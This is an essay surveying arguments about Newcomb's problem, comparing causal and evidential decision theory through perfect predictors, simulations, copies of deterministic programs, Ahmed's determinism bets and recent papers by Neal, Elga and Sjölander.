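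Wolpert and Benford prove that the two can't both be right about the same game. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever option Ruth takes, and she is equally likely to take either. Then she takes one box in 90% of the cases in which it forecast one box, but in only 10% of those in which it forecast two. Realist requires her choice to be statistically independent of the forecast, and here it isn't. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless Ruth is certain to take a particular option. Wolpert and Benford therefore call perfect accuracy a red herring. In their view, nobody can say what Ruth should do without first specifying which game she is playing.

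Benford had also worked with William Newcomb, and reports that Newcomb would have taken one box. His reason was "Why fight a God-like being?"

Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the one thing that makes the puzzle interesting. Two-boxers claim that the choice doesn't *cause* the forecast, and they can do so without claiming that the two are statistically independent. Wolpert and Benford's mathematics describes how likely things are to occur together, and doesn't distinguish these claims.

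Because of this omission, Wolpert and Benford's analysis oddly doesn't depend on whether the prediction comes before or after the choice. They say it would be the same even if the "predictor" simply watched what Ruth did. But if the predictor watched her and then filled the box, taking only one box would cause her to get the million. Causal decision theorists would then switch to taking one box, so an analysis that treats the two cases alike can't show that their original answer belonged to a different game.

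### Did Ruth decide before the scan?

One online essay accepts the story but moves the decision earlier. It begins with a version in which you write a computer program to play for you. A human programmer reads your code, predicts without error what it will do, and fills the boxes accordingly. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that you should submit a program that takes one box.

The essay then has the program play a series of games. In some, the reader has filled the boxes on the basis of the code, and in others somebody has filled them at random. The program is told which kind of game it is playing. Both sides again agree that it should take one box in the first kind and both boxes in the second. In another version, the computers have a virus, so you sit at a keypad and press the buttons that your program would have pressed. If you depart from your code, you have to start again.

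The essay argues that Newcomb's player is in the same position as the person at the keypad. Once something has fixed all of an agent's later acts, the agent has passed what the essay calls a determinism point. After that, the agent only carries out a decision and should count as part of the environment. On this account, Ruth made her choice before the machine scanned her, when she last thought about a problem of this kind and formed a view about it. If she has always called herself a one-boxer but takes both boxes and finds only $1,000, the scan shows that she never really believed in one-boxing.

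In another of the writer's cases, there is once again a decision to make, because the predictor scans only your brain and can't foresee what other people will say to you. You ring two decision theorists, one from each camp, and promise to do whatever they agree on. They agree that you should take both boxes, because the prediction of what you would have done alone doesn't depend on what they decide.

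In the program versions, the two camps agree about what to submit, but they hardly disagreed about that before. The program you submit causes the reader to fill the boxes accordingly, so causal decision theory recommends the one-boxing program. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point in a comment on Aaronson's post. Just before the predictor collects its last data, you are better off being someone who will take one box, but once you are choosing, you are better off taking both. Game theorists call this time inconsistency, and it is common. For example, a government may want to be known for never paying ransoms, but still want to pay when someone takes hostages.

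A bigger difficulty is that the writer's rule also implies that the earlier decision wasn't a decision. If the laws of nature and the past determine everything, the determinism point came long before Ruth was born, and she was already bound to reach the conclusion she reached about Newcomb's problem years ago. By the same rule, the person who submits the program isn't deciding anything either. In the essay's last scenario, the predictor has examined every particle in the observable universe and knows which books people will write in future. The writer still says that you decided several years earlier, but such a predictor could have known that decision in advance too.

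The rule could avoid this only by treating the scan as the moment that fixes the choice, but a scan that merely reads Ruth's brain does not fix her choice. If she had never heard of Newcomb's problem, she might spend an hour thinking about it after the scan, and her decision would come from that thinking even though the machine had predicted it. The person at the keypad is different because someone will make her start again if she presses the wrong button.

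Viger and colleagues also think that the choice starts before the prediction, but they conclude that the decision is real and that the rational choice is to take one box. They compare it to a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through can't affect the shot, because the ball has already gone, so a golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop swinging once she has hit the ball. If she does, she will hit bad shots, because people can't swing well while planning to stop. Likewise, they say, the interview with the predictor and the final choice are parts of one process, connected by a rational person's beliefs and intentions.

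The comparison works better for someone who plans her choice before the interview than for a player who first hears the rules afterwards and has all day to think. Neal criticises views of this kind for denying the familiar fact that a person can think again and reach a different conclusion. A perfect predictor would have to foresee that change of mind too, but foreseeing it doesn't make it part of the person's earlier view.

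### Copies that choose together

Many one-boxers think the choice is real and takes place in front of the boxes. An online essay on whether people can "control" the past argues for this view using the example of a deterministic computer program whose only goal is to get money for itself. The program and a perfect copy of it are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself.

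Neither program can influence the other, so causal decision theory recommends keeping the $1,000, which leaves a program $1,000 better off whatever its copy does. Two copies that follow this advice get $1,000 each, while two that send the money get $1,000,000 each. These are the only possible results, because two runs of the same deterministic program with the same inputs can't differ. In the essay's example, each room has a whiteboard, and a copy that wants some words to appear on the other's board only has to write them on its own.

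It is a stretch to call this control. Writing on one board doesn't put ink on the other, each copy "controls" the other equally, and the program they share produces both messages. Whether or not it is control, the dominance argument requires each copy to consider a logically impossible result, in which the copies do different things. A perfect predictor that runs an exact copy of the player comes close to this case.

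The author also admits feeling drawn to two-boxing. Suppose the predictor was your great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. It seems strange to leave the $1,000 there. With the usual prizes, one-boxing still has the higher evidential value, at $800,000 against $201,000, but people may find it harder to believe that a dead relative's guess tracks their choice.

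Aaronson also uses a copy to argue for one-boxing. He defines "you" as anything that can predict your behaviour as well as you can, so a perfect simulation of you is you. He thinks the predictor must run such a simulation to predict whether you will take one box. So while you are deciding, you can't know whether you are the person in the room or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box leads the predictor to put the million in the box. This requires no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box.

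Aaronson's solution works only if predicting you requires a simulation with thoughts of its own. A commenter on his post pointed out that if the solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player knew and accepted it. The predictor would then not need to simulate the player, and players who could count on being predicted to one-box would do better to take both boxes. In the versions where the player is a program, a predictor that reads the player's code doesn't need a simulation either, as long as the program is simple enough to understand without running it.

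### Splitting the problem into cases

The writer who proposed the choice between a cookie and a bonk on the head argues that people can't avoid the perfect predictor by pointing out that real ones make mistakes. Any decision can be divided into a case in which the predictor is right and a case in which it is wrong. The writer says the rival decision theories all combine these cases in the same way, so if they give different answers to the whole problem, they must give different answers to one of the cases. They all recommend taking both boxes when the predictor is wrong, so they must differ about the case in which it is right, where the player can't take both boxes and find the million.

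The weak step is the claim that everyone combines these cases in the same way. Whether the predictor is right depends partly on what Ruth does. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the million is already in the closed box. The predictor then has a 90% chance of being right if she takes one box and a 10% chance if she takes both. A causal decision theorist therefore won't treat the predictor's chance of being right as fixed when comparing the two acts. The theorist will instead use cases that Ruth's act can't affect, such as the box being full or empty. David Lewis insisted that a causal decision theorist should weigh these cases by how likely they are, not by how likely they are *given* the act. Neal quotes this passage from Lewis in reply to Wolpert and Benford.

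The writer accepted a correspondent's suggestion of a better division, between the case where the forecast is sensitive to what Ruth will do and the case where it is a guess. For example, a predictor that reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin is right 97.5% of the time. Ruth's act doesn't affect which case she is in, so everyone can combine the two cases in the same way.

Given this division into cases, the writer is right that the dispute must also arise when the predictor doesn't guess. But Gibbard and Harper already accept that, and say that Ruth should take both boxes there too. To refute them, the writer has to show that it is a mistake to hold the contents of the box fixed when imagining the other act, and the division doesn't show this.

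Not every good predictor is a perfect one that sometimes guesses. One predictor that is right 80% of the time might be infallible 60% of the time and toss a coin otherwise. Another might look up which church people attend and know nothing about how an individual reasons. The writer conceded that such predictors are not always equivalent. Someone could consistently take one box with the first and both boxes with the second.

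### The case for both boxes in a determined world

Two-boxers often ask the player to imagine a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see into the closed one. The friend can't speak, but whatever is in the box, he would want her to take both, and it seems foolish to ignore advice she knows he would give. With a perfect predictor, though, nobody ever follows this advice when the closed box is full. The friend sees every player either take only the full box and leave $1,000 behind, or take both boxes and get only $1,000.

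One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxers are so rational. Gibbard and Harper answered that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. On their view, the one-boxers found $1 million in the box but left $1,000 behind, while the two-boxers faced an empty box and did the best they could. The satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks this answer. In it, experts on avoiding electric shocks stick their fingers into certain outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and first-year students leave the outlets alone and are unharmed.

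The joke is effective, but it doesn't refute the two-boxer, who can say that the experts are unlucky in the situations they face. Ahmed poses a harder problem for causal decision theory, without a predictor who rewards anybody. He imagines that you are certain determinism is true and must take one of two bets on whether the past was such that it would cause you to take Bet 2.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
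|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet 1, because you can't affect the past and Bet 1 pays more whether the statement is true or false. But you know before you choose that if you take Bet 1, the past caused you to take it, so the statement is false and you lose $1. You also know that if you take Bet 2, the statement is true and you win $1.

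The bets have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but the past takes the place of the forecast. They also avoid the complaint that someone is unfairly rewarding irrational people. A causal decision theorist can still recommend Bet 1 and say that if the past had determined you to take Bet 2, you would win $10 by taking Bet 1 instead. For that to happen, a law of nature would have to fail. Lewis accepted that a law would have failed if someone whose act was determined had acted differently, but accepting this about an act nobody performed is different from betting money on it when you are certain that no law will fail.

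Toby Solomon argued in 2021 that causal decision theory has a more basic problem than one bad recommendation, because it can leave Ruth unable to calculate the expected value of taking both boxes. If she thinks her choice may be determined, some of the states she has to consider include a past and laws of nature that guarantee one-boxing. Causal decision theory requires her to evaluate taking both boxes in such a state. That combination is contradictory, so it has no sensible value, but the theory still gives it some weight. Evidential decision theory avoids the problem because it gives no weight to a state that rules out the act under consideration.

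In 2022, Adam Elga, who is attracted to causal decision theory himself, described the conflict as between two judgments. The first is that Ruth should take both boxes when doing so is better whatever is already in them. The second is that if she is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true and cares only about speaking the truth, she should answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is true. Elga proved that no theory can guarantee both judgments if it evaluates each act by supposing that the person performs it. Roughly, when Ruth supposes that she does something she was determined not to do, she must also suppose that either the past or the laws are different. If she supposes a different past, she loses the argument for taking both boxes. If she supposes different laws, she is supposing that the deterministic theory is false, so answering "yes" would be a mistake.

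These arguments show that two-boxers can't treat a perfect predictor as a special case with no wider importance, because anyone who is certain of determinism faces the same difficulty even without a predictor. The arguments don't prove that one-boxing is right, since a causal decision theorist might give up one of Elga's judgments or look for a different way to evaluate acts.

### How the predictor gets it right

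Two papers from 2026 try to make progress by specifying how the predictor works. Neal was partly answering José Luis Bermúdez, who had challenged other philosophers to describe a complete and believable Newcomb problem.

Neal first considers a predictor that uses statistics about groups, and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor may know which church people attend, which library books they borrow or how well they bowl. Its predictions are right 80% of the time, but you don't know how it makes them. Neal thinks that if you did, and knew all the causes connecting your choice with the forecast, you would clearly see that you should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible explanation of the predictor's success, Neal concludes that you should take both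 boxes even without knowing which explanation is correct.

For nearly perfect accuracy, Neal considers a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts. Neal reaches the same answer as Aaronson, which is to take only one box, but shows that even causal decision theory recommends it. Suppose you are equally likely to be the real player or the simulated one. If you are real, taking one box instead of two costs you $1,000. If you are simulated, it gets the real player an extra $1,000,000. The average gain from taking one box is (−1,000 + 1,000,000)/2 = $499,500.

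This calculation assumes that a simulated person would be conscious and would care what happens to the real one. If you would care only about your simulated self, which will probably stop running soon after you decide, causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes. Neal also accepts that the case may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, because you no longer know that the predictor has already filled the boxes.

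Even this predictor would not predict human beings perfectly. According to quantum physics, nobody can copy a physical system's complete state without disturbing it, and a small error might change what a person decides. Neal thinks it would be easy to perfectly predict an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, since someone could run an exact copy on a faster machine. But he doubts that the right choice for such an AI must also be right for a human.

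Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which rule of choice a government should teach everyone so that they leave with as much money as possible. The answer depends on how much the rule a person follows affects the forecast. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone followed causal instead of evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, each person then gains $1,000 from the open box but loses an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the closed one, so they do better only if Δ is below 0.001.

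| How the predictor works | What the paper supports |
|---|---|
| Statistics about groups (Neal) | Take both boxes |
| A conscious simulation of the player (Neal) | Take one box |
| The rule people follow hardly affects the forecast (Sjölander) | Teach causal decision theory |
| The rule people follow completely determines the forecast (Sjölander) | Teach evidential decision theory |

Sjölander's result is about what to teach before the predictor makes its forecast, so a causal decision theorist can accept it and still take both boxes once they are on the table. The submitted programs have the same limitation. But the result also shows that a perfect record doesn't settle even the question of what to teach. Suppose two predictors have been right every time, one by testing for a gene that makes some people two-boxers and the other by scanning brains to detect what people have learned. If a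 school then taught everyone to take one box, the gene test's results would stay the same, and the carriers would take one box and find it empty. The brain scanner would forecast their new choice, and they would get the million.
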